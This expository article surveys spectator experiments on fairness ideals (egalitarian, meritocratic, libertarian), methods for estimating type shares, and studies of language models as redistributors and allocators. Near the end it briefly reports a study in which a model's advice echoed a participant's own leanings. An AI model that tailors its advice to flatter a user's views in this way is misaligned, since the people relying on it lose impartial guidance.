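# Eliciting which fairness ideal a language model applies when it redistributes between others

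## Spectator experiments and three ideas of fairness

Economists use spectator experiments to find out what people regard as a fair division of money. The spectator divides money between other people and gains or loses nothing by the choice. In the version most relevant here, two workers have done the same small online job, but worker A has 6 dollars for it and worker B has nothing. The spectator learns why, for instance that A won a lottery or got more done, and can then move some, all or none of the money to B. From many such choices, economists infer fairness ideals, which are rules for which division is fair given how the earnings came about. Researchers can give a language model the same choices and try to infer its fairness ideal from the answers.

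### Why the person who decides has no stake

Suppose someone divides 10 dollars between herself and a stranger and keeps 6. She may think that 6 is her fair share, or she may think that 5 is fair but want the extra dollar anyway. Her choice looks the same in both cases.

The economist James Konow (2000) argued in *Fair Shares* that a personal stake tempts people to take more than they think is fair, and also to revise their view of what is fair so that they can take more in good conscience. To test this, Konow had pairs of students earn money for a joint account by folding letters and stuffing them into envelopes. A "dictator", the economists' term for someone who divides a sum without anyone being able to object, then split the account. Some dictators belonged to the pair. Others, called "benevolent" dictators, sat in a separate room and received a flat 5 dollars for splitting the account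 of two strangers.

In one version every student finished ten letters, but Konow credited one member of each pair with more money per letter and told the dictators that the difference was arbitrary. The benevolent dictators ignored the difference, giving the student with the higher credit 50.8 per cent on average, and 87.5 per cent of them split the account exactly in half. Dictators who held the higher credit themselves kept 59.2 per cent. In another version every letter earned the same amount, but the students finished different numbers of letters. The benevolent dictators divided the money roughly in proportion to the letters finished. Dictators with a stake had done 51.6 per cent of the work on average but took 64.4 per cent of the money.

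Konow then asked the dictators who had received the higher credit to divide money between two strangers, one of whom had the same lucky credit. They gave that stranger 55.8 per cent, although they no longer had a stake in the split, so some of the bias seems to have persisted. The groups were small, with 24 to 36 decisions each, and came from a single university, but people with and without a stake differed in both versions.

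*Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow 2006, published in a journal in 2009) traces the impartial spectator to David Hume and especially to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). The philosopher John Rawls offered a competing picture of impartiality, the "original position", in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. Smith's spectator, as Konow reads him, may know everything relevant but has no stake in the outcome, a condition that an experimenter can come close to with living people. Konow studied the effect of information using survey vignettes, with no paid choices. One group read a short case, such as how far a pulp mill should cut its pollution, and another read the same case with more of the relevant facts. Opinions in the better-informed group were closer together. On this account, spectators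 who know little may share a fairness ideal and still disagree because they fill the gaps with different guesses.

Researchers can also keep the decider's own stake in the outcome and try to subtract its effect afterwards. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had 96 business students in Norway invest money at a randomly set rate of return, which doubled the investment for some and quadrupled it for others. Each student then proposed how to divide the combined proceeds with another student. The researchers wrote three ideals as formulas and estimated the weight that students put on fairness, together with the share of students who held each ideal: equal halves (43.5 per cent), shares in proportion to investment (38.1 per cent), and each person keeping what he or she had produced (18.4 per cent). The method revealed little about individual students. Seventy-five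 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals required, so their offers did not show which ideal they held.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted this because spectators never have to show that they would give up anything for their principle, and answers that require no sacrifice may change considerably with the wording of the question. That objection still stands, but a spectator's choice can be treated directly as a view of the fair division, with no correction for self-interest. In 2013 Cappelen and co-authors introduced a spectator model of their own.

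### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

The later experiments work with three ideals. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, define each by the share of the money that the worker without earnings ought to get:

| Fairness ideal | B's fair share if A won a lottery | B's fair share if A was more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | one half | one half |
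| Meritocrat | one half | less than one half |
| Libertarian | nothing | nothing |

An egalitarian holds that equal pay is fair whether luck or performance caused the inequality. A meritocrat holds that inequality is fair if it comes from performance but not if it comes from luck. Meritocrats can disagree about how much more the better performer should get, so a spectator who gives A 4 of the 6 dollars and one who gives A all 6 may both be meritocrats.

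In this literature, "libertarian" means only that the initial earnings are fair whatever their source, which is much narrower than its meaning in political philosophy, where it covers a family of theories about self-ownership, legitimate property and the limits of the state. Almås and colleagues present their definition as an interpretation of the libertarian principle of non-interference, and they agree with a referee that in practice it means finding the status quo fair. Their libertarian thinks that the lottery winner owns the 6 dollars just as the better worker does. A later review, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), adds the condition that the procedure which produced the inequality was itself fair. An honest lottery meets that condition, but a great deal of real-world luck, such as being born to rich parents, is harder to judge by it. A spectator's choice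 about a lottery does not reveal how they would judge those cases.

The middle ideal has also changed slightly. In the 2007 study it was "liberal egalitarian", meaning that people are responsible only for what they control, which in that experiment was their investment. This matches Konow's accountability principle, under which someone who stuffs twice as many envelopes deserves twice as much, but a physical handicap or an arbitrary pay rate should make no difference. The meritocrats in the 2020 study reward performance, which depends on talent as well as choice.

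### The experiment with American and Norwegian spectators

Almås and colleagues hired 1,334 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for a fee of 2 dollars and the chance to earn more. Each worker completed three assignments, two of unscrambling sentences and one of recognising codes. The workers learned only afterwards how their pay for an assignment would be decided. The researchers matched them in pairs at random, and one member of each pair would start with 6 dollars and the other with nothing, depending on a lottery or on who had been more productive. The workers were not told whether they had started with the 6 dollars, but they knew that a third person would see the result and could redistribute the money.

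The spectators were 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, whom survey companies recruited to resemble the population in age, gender and region. Each spectator made one decision about a real pair of workers and was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the task, called treatments. In the Luck treatment, worker A had won the 6 dollars in a lottery, and the spectator could choose any split in whole dollars, from 6 for A and 0 for B to 0 for A and 6 for B. In the Merit treatment, A had received the money for being the more productive worker, and the seven options were the same. The Efficiency treatment also used a lottery, but each dollar that B gained cost A two dollars. This left four options, which in dollars for A and B were 6 and 0, 4 and 1, 2 and 2, or 0 and 3.

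The researchers wrote the rest of the instructions to rule out other reasons for a choice. They told spectators that the decision was anonymous and, unlike an answer to an ordinary survey question, had consequences for real people. Spectators knew that the workers had not heard about the payment before doing the assignment, so they could not suppose that workers in the lottery version had tried less hard. They also knew that the workers would receive their money without further explanation, so redistributing could not disappoint a worker who had won the 6 dollars. The instructions did not indicate the workers' nationality.

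The workers' hopes turned out to matter little. In a follow-up with 1,340 new spectators, the researchers told some that the workers did know the lottery result, and this hardly changed the spectators' choices.

The Merit treatment rewards productivity, which can come from talent as well as effort. Spectators learned who had been more productive, but not by how much, what the task was, or whether A had tried harder or was simply faster at spotting codes. Almås and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and note that these details may matter to people's judgement. A spectator who leaves A with everything might be rewarding hard work, talent or output itself. One who divides the money equally might reject merit as a basis for pay, or might only doubt that A deserved credit for the difference in output.

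The wording also needs checking before reuse, because the article's appendix appears to contain two copying errors. The Merit instructions say that productivity would decide the earnings, but then say that worker A "won the lottery". The last Efficiency option pays worker B 1 dollar, where the main text has 3. In a prompt for a language model, the first error would contradict the one fact that separates the Merit treatment from the Luck treatment.

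### Measuring the choice

To compare choices, the researchers compute the implemented Gini, the inequality that a spectator leaves between the two workers:

implemented Gini = |income of A − income of B| / total income

If A ends up with 5 dollars and B with 1, the implemented Gini is the difference divided by the total, which is 4/6, or 0.67. An equal split gives 0, and leaving everything with one worker gives 1. Dividing by the total keeps the measure usable when redistribution destroys money. For example, one option in the Efficiency treatment leaves A with 4 dollars and B with 1, which gives 3/5, or 0.60. The measure does not show which worker received more, so 1 dollar for A and 5 for B also gives 0.67. This is harmless with human spectators, since fewer than 1 per cent gave B the larger amount.

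Across the three treatments, the Americans left an average Gini of 0.43 and the Norwegians 0.24. Replacing luck with merit raised the Gini by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Putting a price on redistribution raised it by only 0.011 and 0.049, respectively, and neither increase was significant at the 5 per cent level. Meritocrats were the most common type in both countries, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway. The same team has since used a similar design in 60 countries, as Almås and colleagues report in the 2022 review.

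A small model connects these choices to the ideals. Let y be the share of the money that the spectator gives to worker B, and m the share that the spectator thinks fair. The spectator chooses y to make the following quantity as large as possible:

V = −(β/2)(y − m)² − c·y

The first term is the discomfort of departing from the fair share. It grows with the square of the departure, so a large unfairness weighs much more than a small one. The number β (beta) is the weight that the spectator gives to fairness relative to efficiency. The second term is the waste: c is the cost of redistribution, and the more the spectator gives B, the more money disappears. A little more for B reduces the unfairness at a rate of β(m − y) and adds waste at a rate of c. The best choice lies where the two rates are equal:

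y = m − c/β

When redistribution costs nothing, as in the Luck and Merit treatments, c is zero and y equals m, so in the model the spectator gives B exactly the fair share. Egalitarians and libertarians have the same m whether luck or performance caused the inequality, while meritocrats do not, so in the model any gap between Luck and Merit choices comes from meritocrats. When redistribution is costly, the spectator gives B less than the fair share, and nothing once c/β reaches m. Libertarians face no trade-off here, because their m is already zero. Almås and colleagues have to assume that the cost affects the spectator's choice but not their view of the fair share in order to read the Efficiency treatment this way.

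The Efficiency treatment is limited in what it can detect because it offers only four options, which give B 0, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the money that remains. For a spectator who thinks half is fair, the formula gives a preferred share of 40 per cent when c/β = 0.1. That share is not on offer, so the spectator chooses the nearest option, the equal split. The spectator moves to 4 dollars for A and 1 for B only when c/β passes 0.15, and leaves everything with A only when it passes 0.4. The small effect of cost in the data therefore rules out a strong taste for efficiency among most of these spectators, but the treatment would not have detected a mild one.

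### Language models and the people their advice affects

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further so that the likely continuations are also useful answers. When given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software randomly draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce an equal split in one conversation and no redistribution in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary, and a low setting makes the answers more alike, but not always identical.

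A run is one response in a fresh conversation with no memory of other responses, so it is a sample from the model's possible answers. If 60 per cent of human spectators split equally, that figure is the share of people who chose to do so, whereas a model that splits equally in 60 per cent of its runs is a single system giving different answers to the same case. The old objection to spectators also applies fully to a model. It has no use for the 6 dollars, so it has no self-interest to remove, but it also can't give up money of its own for a principle in any version of the experiment.

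A model's fairness ideal matters in practice when people ask it for advice on pay, aid or grants. Suppose a manager has a bonus to divide between two salespeople, one of whom was assigned a richer district by chance and sold more. An egalitarian adviser recommends equal bonuses, and a libertarian one recommends bonuses based on sales. A meritocratic adviser has to estimate how much of the gap came from the district, and can get this wrong. The same question arises for an aid officer choosing between a household that lost its harvest to a flood and one that planted too little, and for a committee deciding whether past success should count towards the next grant. The manager may never notice that the advice reflects a view of fairness, and one model may be advising many managers.

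In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested how people react to having their earnings redistributed. The 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens by a coin toss (luck), by counting zeros in grids of digits (effort) and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The experimenters then paired them, showed them both sets of earnings, and let them choose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. The person received a flat payment and was told to make a fair decision. The algorithm relied on a survey in which Chugunova and Luhan had asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what they considered fair for each kind of token. It chose each option with a probability equal to the share of respondents who had chosen it. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48 per cent of respondents had left the tokens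 alone, so the algorithm did so with the same probability.

Participants picked the algorithm in about 63 per cent of their choices. The researchers had expected them to favour it for its impartiality, and in one treatment they gave the human decision-maker a possible reason for favouritism by revealing which of two paintings everyone involved preferred. The share choosing the algorithm barely changed, at about 64 per cent. After seeing the results, however, participants rated human decisions as slightly fairer, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. That difference is only weakly significant and is based on two human decision-makers per session.

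Decisions that followed no recognisable ideal had a much larger effect. For example, equalising the effort tokens while leaving the coin-toss tokens unequal fits none of the ideals. Participants rated such decisions 1.38 points lower on fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. Decisions that followed an ideal other than the participant's own were not rated measurably lower. The algorithm made decisions that fit no ideal in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the humans, because it drew separately for each type of token.

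Chugunova and Luhan liken their algorithm to a language model because both produce decisions from data about what people have said. The likeness is only partial, since a language model takes in the whole case at once and can apply a single ideal to all three kinds of token. It may still apply different ideals to two pairs of employees in the same position, with each answer coherent when read alone. The experiment did not test whether people would punish that inconsistency as severely, and an employee would have to see a colleague's case to notice it.

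## How choices are turned into fairness types

A fairness ideal is a rule for several situations, but each spectator in the American and Norwegian experiment made only one choice. Someone who splits a lottery win equally may be an egalitarian, who would also split the money equally if one person had performed better, or a meritocrat, who would not. Almås and colleagues therefore estimate type shares, the percentages of a population who hold each ideal, by comparing spectators in the Luck treatment with other spectators in the Merit treatment. To label individuals, researchers need either several choices from each person or a case in which every ideal recommends a different division.

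### Type shares from one choice per person

The estimator needs four percentages. From the Merit treatment it takes the share of spectators who divide equally (E) and the share who give more to the better performer (P). From the Luck treatment it takes the share who give more to the lottery winner (W) and the share who give the winner everything (Z). Then:

egalitarians = E

meritocrats = P − W

libertarians = Z

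other = 1 − E − (P − W) − Z

An equal split in Merit suggests an egalitarian, because meritocrats and libertarians both want the better performer to have more. Leaving the winner with everything in Luck suggests a libertarian, because egalitarians and meritocrats would split equally there. The share of meritocrats is the share of spectators who favour the better performer in Merit minus the share who favour the winner in Luck. The subtraction removes spectators who would favour any winner, regardless of performance.

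| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Merit: equal split (E) | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Merit: more to the better performer (P) | about 84% | about 64% |
| Luck: more to the winner (W) | about 46% | about 22% |
| Luck: everything to the winner (Z) | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| **Egalitarians** | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| **Meritocrats** | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| **Libertarians** | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| **Other** | 17.7% | 8.1% |

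The figures for P and W are approximate. They are inferred from the shares who split equally, which is possible because hardly anyone gave worker B the larger amount. In the Luck condition, 53.5 per cent of Americans and 78.4 per cent of Norwegians split equally.

Rearranging the last formula shows who the "other" spectators are:

other = (1 − E − P) + (W − Z)

The first bracket is the share who put the better performer behind in Merit, which is close to zero. The second is the share who left the lottery winner ahead in Luck but took away some of the money. Nearly all of the 17.7 per cent in the United States comes from this second group. Neither bracket can be negative, so the three named types can never add up to more than 100 per cent. The meritocratic share can be negative, however, if more spectators favour the winner in Luck than in Merit.

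The meritocratic share is less precise than the others because it is calculated by subtraction, so it contains the chance errors of both groups. With roughly 333 Americans in each treatment, the standard error (the typical size of chance error) is about 2 percentage points for the egalitarian share and 3.4 for the meritocratic share.

Meritocrats are about equally common in the two countries, and the 5-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.313). Almås and colleagues suggest in their 2022 review that the United States can look unusually meritocratic when people don't distinguish meritocrats from libertarians, since both accept that the better performer earns more.

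The type shares also help to interpret the merit effect, the rise in implemented Gini when performance replaces luck, which was 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Suppose every spectator held one of the three ideals. Egalitarians would leave a Gini of 0 in both treatments and libertarians a Gini of 1 in both. Meritocrats would leave 0 in Luck and some larger amount, g, in Merit. The merit effect would then be the share of meritocrats multiplied by g. This gives a g of about 0.52 for the United States and 0.36 for Norway, so the average meritocrat would leave the better performer with about 4.60 of the 6 dollars in the United States and 4.10 in Norway. These figures are rough because the "other" spectators may also respond to performance. How the remaining spectators divide between egalitarians and libertarians cannot be inferred from the merit effect alone, and also requires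 the level of inequality that people accept after a lottery.

The estimator does not use the Efficiency treatment, in which redistribution was costly. The cost hardly changed the average Gini and did little to discourage equal splits. The share of Americans who split equally was 53.5 per cent when redistribution was free and 58.1 per cent when it was costly. The Norwegian share fell slightly, from 78.4 to 76.0 per cent.

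### What the estimator assumes

Each spectator sees a randomly chosen treatment, so the two groups should contain about the same mix of people. Almås and colleagues also assume that the treatment does not change a spectator's fairness ideal. Without these conditions, the groups' choices could differ simply because the groups contained different kinds of people.

The remaining assumptions concern the choice each spectator did not make. The first is that anyone who divides equally in Merit would also have divided equally in Luck. The second is that anyone who gives the winner everything in Luck would also have given the better performer everything in Merit. The third is that nobody who favours the better performer in Merit would have given the lottery winner less than the loser in Luck.

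The formula for meritocrats depends on this because P − W equals the share of people who would favour the winner only in Merit, minus the share who would favour the winner only in Luck. If 5 per cent of a population belonged to the second group, the estimate of meritocrats would be 5 points too low. Some of these people would also count as egalitarians if they saw Merit, or as libertarians if they saw Luck. Their view is unusual but coherent. A spectator might respect the result of an honest lottery and still think it unfair to pay one worker 6 dollars and the other nothing for what may have been a tiny difference in output.

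The estimator's labels therefore belong to populations. The table lists the ideals that fit each choice, if spectators follow their ideal exactly:

| Choice | Ideals that fit |
|---|---|
| Luck, equal split | egalitarian, meritocratic |
| Luck, everything to the winner | libertarian |
| Luck, winner ahead but without everything | none |
| Merit, equal split | egalitarian |
| Merit, better performer ahead but without everything | meritocratic |
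| Merit, everything to the better performer | meritocratic, libertarian |

The most common choice in Luck was the equal split, which fits two ideals. If the American estimates are right, about seven in ten of the people who chose it were meritocrats, but the data can't be used to tell which ones. Even when a choice fits only one ideal, labeling the spectator depends on a guess about what they would have done in the other treatment. For example, a spectator who leaves the better performer with 5 dollars might also have left a lottery winner with 4, which a meritocrat would not do.

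Publications also differ in how they describe libertarians. The 2020 estimator counts as libertarian only spectators who leave the lottery winner with everything. The 2022 review describes libertarians more loosely, as people who accept inequality when luck is its source. Taken literally, this description would raise the American share from 29 to about 46 per cent and leave almost nobody in the "other" category.

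### Several choices from the same person

In *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave each spectator all three treatments in random order. The spectators were 271 students from two years of the MBA programme at Cornell University. The workers had spent five minutes turning short words into number codes, and either a coin flip or the number of words completed decided who started with 6 dollars. The spectators could move money in steps of 50 cents.

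This design let the researchers classify the same students in two ways. They applied the population estimator to each student's first choice, leaving out students who saw the costly case first. They then labeled each student directly, using both the luck choice and the performance choice. Students who split equally in both cases were egalitarians, and those who moved nothing in either case were libertarians. Meritocrats split equally after the coin flip and gave strictly more to the better performer in the performance case.

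| | First choices only | Both choices of each student |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| Meritocrats | 22.6% | 28.7% |
| Libertarians | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Other | 44.3% | 49.4% |

The two sets of shares do not differ significantly (p = 0.27), but the test is weak because only 95 students saw the luck case first and 91 the performance case. The full table of paired choices is more informative because it shows what the estimator has to assume. After the coin flip, 23.0 per cent of students left the winner with everything, but only 15.3 per cent also left the better performer with everything. So a third of the students who would have been classed as libertarians from the luck choice alone took money from the better performer. Similarly, 10.0 per cent split equally in the performance case, but only 6.5 per cent did so in both cases. About 4 per cent favoured the winner of the coin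 flip but not the better performer, a pattern the estimator rules out.

The estimate of meritocrats was less sensitive. Subtraction on the paired choices gives 26.7 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent whom the researchers labelled directly. The errors partly cancel in the subtraction. The single-choice shares of egalitarians and libertarians, however, include everyone who happened to choose the matching option once. Some of these students may hold unusual views, and others may have chosen carelessly.

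Asking for several choices lets earlier answers influence later ones. A student who has just split a coin-flip prize equally may notice the contrast in the performance case and exaggerate the difference. The merit effect was 0.191 using first choices only and 0.240 using all choices, a gap that could be due to chance. The order of the cases made no clear difference overall, although students who saw the performance case last left a Gini 0.087 higher than those who saw it first. The cost of redistribution mattered much more among these students than in the general population, raising the Gini by about 0.2 whether first choices or all choices were used.

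Almost half of the students fitted none of the three ideals. The most common pattern among them was to give the loser more after a coin flip than after a difference in performance, but less than half in both cases. For example, a student might leave the winner of the coin flip with 4 dollars and the better performer with 5. Preuss and colleagues call these students moderates and describe them as "weak meritocrats". They made up 19.5 per cent of all students and 39.5 per cent of the unclassified ones. Their average Gini was 0.624, compared with 0.367 for the meritocrats.

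The population estimator does not count weak meritocrats as meritocrats. They favour the winner in Merit, which adds to P, and also in Luck, which adds to W, so subtracting W from P removes them. They are classed as "other", together with people who ignore the source of inequality but prefer a partial transfer. About 14 per cent of the MBA students moved 1 dollar in both cases or 2 dollars in both. The 17.7 per cent of "other" spectators in the American population sample could be either kind, because each person made only one choice.

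Careless clicking does not seem to explain the pattern, since the unclassified students took as long over their choices as the rest and passed an attention check equally often. The same pattern accounted for 24.5 per cent of choices among 167 undergraduate business students at Cornell. The researchers also argue that moderates have a distinct view of why inequality exists. When asked an open question about the main cause of inequality in the United States, only 4 per cent of moderates mentioned historical or systemic causes, compared with 25 per cent of meritocrats. This is much weaker evidence than the choices themselves, because it compares 26 moderates with 36 meritocrats, most of whom wrote ten words or fewer.

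The estimates also vary widely among studies of the general public. Preuss and colleagues applied the one-choice estimator to four broadly representative American samples and found libertarian shares from 8.7 to 39.8 per cent and meritocratic shares from 36.7 to 60.3 per cent. The samples came from different years and survey panels, and the experiments differed in the sum at stake and the size of the steps in which spectators could transfer it. Step size matters because spectators count as libertarian only if they transfer nothing. A spectator who would transfer 10 cents as a gesture may transfer nothing if the smallest step is a dollar, and so be counted as a libertarian. The sample with 10-cent steps had the smallest libertarian share, but the sample with the largest share used 50-cent steps rather than whole dollars, so step size cannot be the only reason for the variation.

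Despite these difficulties, the individual labels predict opinions outside the experiment. Harrs and Sterba's *Fairness and support for redistribution* combined such choices with large surveys in the United States and five European countries. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed widely in their support for tax and transfer policies. The belief that merit explains success predicted meritocrats' policy views strongly and everyone else's more weakly. The definitions imply this difference, since only a meritocrat's judgement of inequality depends on what caused it.

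### A case in which every ideal gives a different answer

A single choice is ambiguous in Luck and Merit because two ideals can recommend the same division. Cappelen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2007 by letting both the investments and the rates of return differ. The same structure works with tasks and pay rates.

Suppose worker A does 30 tasks at 10 cents each and worker B does 10 tasks at 50 cents each. Chance set the rates, and the workers decided how many tasks to do. A has earned 3 dollars and B has earned 5, so there are 8 dollars to divide. Let n be the number of tasks, r the rate and X the total:

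X = n(A) × r(A) + n(B) × r(B) = 30 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.50 = 8

Each ideal then gives an exact fair amount for A:

| Fairness ideal | Formula | A's fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | X / 2 | $4 |
| Meritocratic | X × n(A) / (n(A) + n(B)) | $6 |
| Libertarian | n(A) × r(A) | $3 |

The meritocratic formula ignores the rates and gives A three quarters of the money for doing three quarters of the tasks. This is the liberal egalitarian version from 2007. It is stricter than the meritocratic ideal in the Merit treatment, where giving the better performer any larger share is enough. A spectator can apply the formula only because the case states exactly how much each worker did.

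The two workers must differ in both the number of tasks they did and the rate they were paid. If the rates are the same, earnings are proportional to tasks, so the meritocratic and libertarian amounts coincide. If the workers did equally many tasks, the egalitarian and meritocratic amounts coincide. Their earnings must also differ, because otherwise the libertarian division is an equal split. This would happen if B's rate were 30 cents, since both workers would have earned 3 dollars. It did happen in some pairs in 2007, when one student doubled an investment of 200 kroner and the other quadrupled an investment of 100. If B's rate is 90 cents, the total is 12 dollars and A's fair amounts are evenly spaced, at 6 dollars under the egalitarian ideal, 9 under the meritocratic and 3 under the libertarian.

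Averaging across cases can hide which ideal a model applies. If a researcher swaps the two workers' labels at random, every ideal gives worker A half the money on average, because whatever it doesn't give to A goes to B. The ideals can be told apart by how the division changes with the tasks and the rates.

The students in the 2007 study had a stake in the division, but there is some evidence that people with and without a stake draw similar distinctions. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied inequalities that arose when people took risks. Many stakeholders and many impartial spectators treated inequalities caused by luck differently from those caused by choices.

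### Estimating type shares from noisy choices

In the example with the 8-dollar pot, a spectator who gives A 5 dollars is halfway between the egalitarian 4 and the meritocratic 6. Classifying everyone whose choice doesn't exactly match an ideal as "other" would discard many people who have an ideal but round their answers, miscalculate or hesitate. A mixture model keeps them by treating the population as several types of people who all make errors, and it estimates the share of each type and the size of the errors together.

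The model combines the squared discomfort of an unfair division, introduced earlier, with a random disturbance to the appeal of every option. With a standard assumption about the disturbances, the probability that a spectator of type k gives A the amount x is:

P(x | k) = exp(−θ(x − m_k)²) / Σ_s exp(−θ(s − m_k)²)

m_k is the amount A receives under ideal k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all options s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number θ (theta) measures precision. At θ = 0 every option is equally likely, and when θ is large the spectator chooses the fair amount almost every time.

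Take θ = 1 and options in whole dollars. A spectator then picks the exact fair amount with a probability of about 56 per cent, misses by 1 dollar in a given direction with a probability of 21 per cent, and misses by 2 dollars in a given direction with a probability of 1 per cent. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the population are egalitarians, 40 per cent meritocrats and 20 per cent libertarians. The probability of seeing a choice of 5 dollars is the average over the types:

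0.40 × 0.21 + 0.40 × 0.21 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.17

Egalitarians and meritocrats contribute equally to this total, so a person who chose 5 dollars is equally likely to be either. Suppose the same person judges a second case in which A and B have swapped places. The fair amount for A is then 4 dollars for an egalitarian, 2 for a meritocrat and 5 for a libertarian. If the person gives A 4 dollars, the probability that they are an egalitarian rises to about 97 per cent, so two answers can be enough to classify someone even when each is imprecise.

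For a whole sample, let q_k be the share of type k, and let x_ij be the choice of person i in case j. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed choices under a given set of shares and a given precision, is:

L = Π_i [ Σ_k q_k × Π_j P(x_ij | k) ]

The inner product multiplies the probabilities of one person's choices, assuming the person is of type k. The sum averages over the types, weighted by their shares, because the person's type is unknown. The outer product combines all the people. The estimates are the values of q_k and θ that maximize L, which a computer finds by searching. Multiplying the probabilities of one person's choices is valid only if that person's errors in different cases are independent. If someone misreads every case in the same way, the model will overstate the certainty of that person's type.

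Cappelen and colleagues needed a longer version, because their students also wanted money and cared about fairness to different degrees. They added a term for the student's own income and let the weight on fairness, β, vary from person to person according to a distribution f. Each person's likelihood then also averages over all possible weights:

L_i = Σ_k q_k × ∫ [ Π_j P(x_ij | k, β) ] f(β) dβ

An estimated 43.5 per cent of the students were egalitarians, although only 27 per cent of the offers were equal splits. In the model, an egalitarian who also wants money offers somewhat less than half, and the pattern of a student's offers across cases shows which ideal the student was departing from. The estimated type shares were imprecise, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, because there were only 96 students.

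The researchers also tested whether they needed all three ideals by removing one at a time and refitting the model. Removing the libertarian ideal, which had the smallest share, lowered the log-likelihood from −337.6 to −350.7, so the observed choices were about 500,000 times less probable under the refitted model. Removing either of the other ideals made the fit even worse.

The same exercise shows how much the shares depend on the list of ideals. When the researchers removed the meritocratic ideal, the egalitarian share rose from 43.5 to 67.4 per cent, because the statistical model assigns everyone to one of the remaining types unless the researcher adds an "other" category. If a model with only the three standard ideals were fitted to the MBA students' choices, it would have to divide the moderates among egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, or treat their choices as errors. A researcher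 who suspects a fourth type can add one, such as a compromise that gives A 5 dollars in the 8-dollar case, and test whether the likelihood rises more than would be expected by chance from adding a type.

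## What studies of language models as allocators have found

### An AI in the spectator's place

To identify a language model's fairness ideal, a researcher needs its choices both when luck made the earnings unequal and when performance did. Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, registered an experiment that collects these choices. In the plan, 600 workers do a task and the software pairs them at random. One worker in each pair receives an extra 4 dollars, either for performing better or by a random draw. Then 300 people and 300 independent AI agents act as spectators, with identical instructions. Each spectator decides about one pair of each kind, and can either leave the 4 dollars with the worker who received it or give both workers 2 dollars.

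Paoli plans to sort the human participants into fairness types from their two choices, much as Preuss and colleagues did with MBA students, and the same rule would work for an AI agent. With only two options per choice, the only pattern that fits none of the ideals is an equal split after better performance but not after a random draw. But two options can't identify the "weak meritocrats" found among those students. A spectator who would like to leave the lottery winner with 3 of the 4 dollars is halfway between the options, and could be classified as a libertarian or a meritocrat depending on which one they choose.

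Paoli is mainly interested in how people oversee an AI. After acting as spectators, the 300 people review other spectators' decisions and can pay 30 cents to overrule one. In an earlier study with ChatGPT-4.1 as the AI spectator, the reviewers did not know whether the earnings came from luck or merit, and they overruled the AI no more often than they overruled people. The registration reports this result but not how ChatGPT-4.1 divided the money, so it can't be used to assign the model to one of the types. In the second study, Paoli plans to measure, among other outcomes, the AI agents' choices when earnings come from luck and when they come from merit.

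In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model advised participants as they decided how much of a contest winner's earnings to give to the loser. Participants knew that either performance or a coin flip might have determined the winner. In one conversation, where the chance of a coin flip was 25 per cent, the model said that favouring the winner can feel fair if the participant believes that performance probably mattered, and the participant gave the loser 0.50 out of 3. Such advice depends on the user's own beliefs and leanings, so it is a poor guide to any ideal the model would apply without them.

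### Dividing objects that nobody has earned

Other researchers have mostly given models a different problem, which is to divide objects among people who value them differently. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with two people and three objects. The first person values the objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Different ideas of a good allocation then lead to different answers:

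| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | Total | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object 3 | object 1 | 35 and 35 | 70 | equality |
| object 1 | object 2 | 45 and 40 | 85 | no envy (neither would swap) |
| object 1 | objects 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | 110 | the most for the worse-off person |
| objects 1 and 3 | object 2 | 80 and 40 | 120 | the highest total |

Equality here means that each person puts the same value on what they receive. In this example, it requires giving object 2 to nobody, even though the second person values it at 40.

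Hosseini and Khanna took ten allocation cases from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. They asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the fairest allocation, 100 times per case. In every case, each model's answers differed significantly from the human ones. People most often gave a perfectly equal allocation with no other advantage (12.4 per cent of answers). GPT-4o and Claude most often gave one that was only efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Llama most often gave an allocation with the highest total (30.8 per cent of its answers), and Gemini most often gave one without envy. In a case with exactly one perfectly equal allocation, 32.6 per cent of people proposed it, while GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

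In another case, three people shared three objects and 5 units of money, which could be used to equalise their shares. Giving each person one suitable object produces values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. This solution was found by 55.1 per cent of human participants, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other models'. It wastes nothing, and its total of 135 is only 5 below the maximum, so a preference for efficiency seems a weak explanation for why the models missed it so often.

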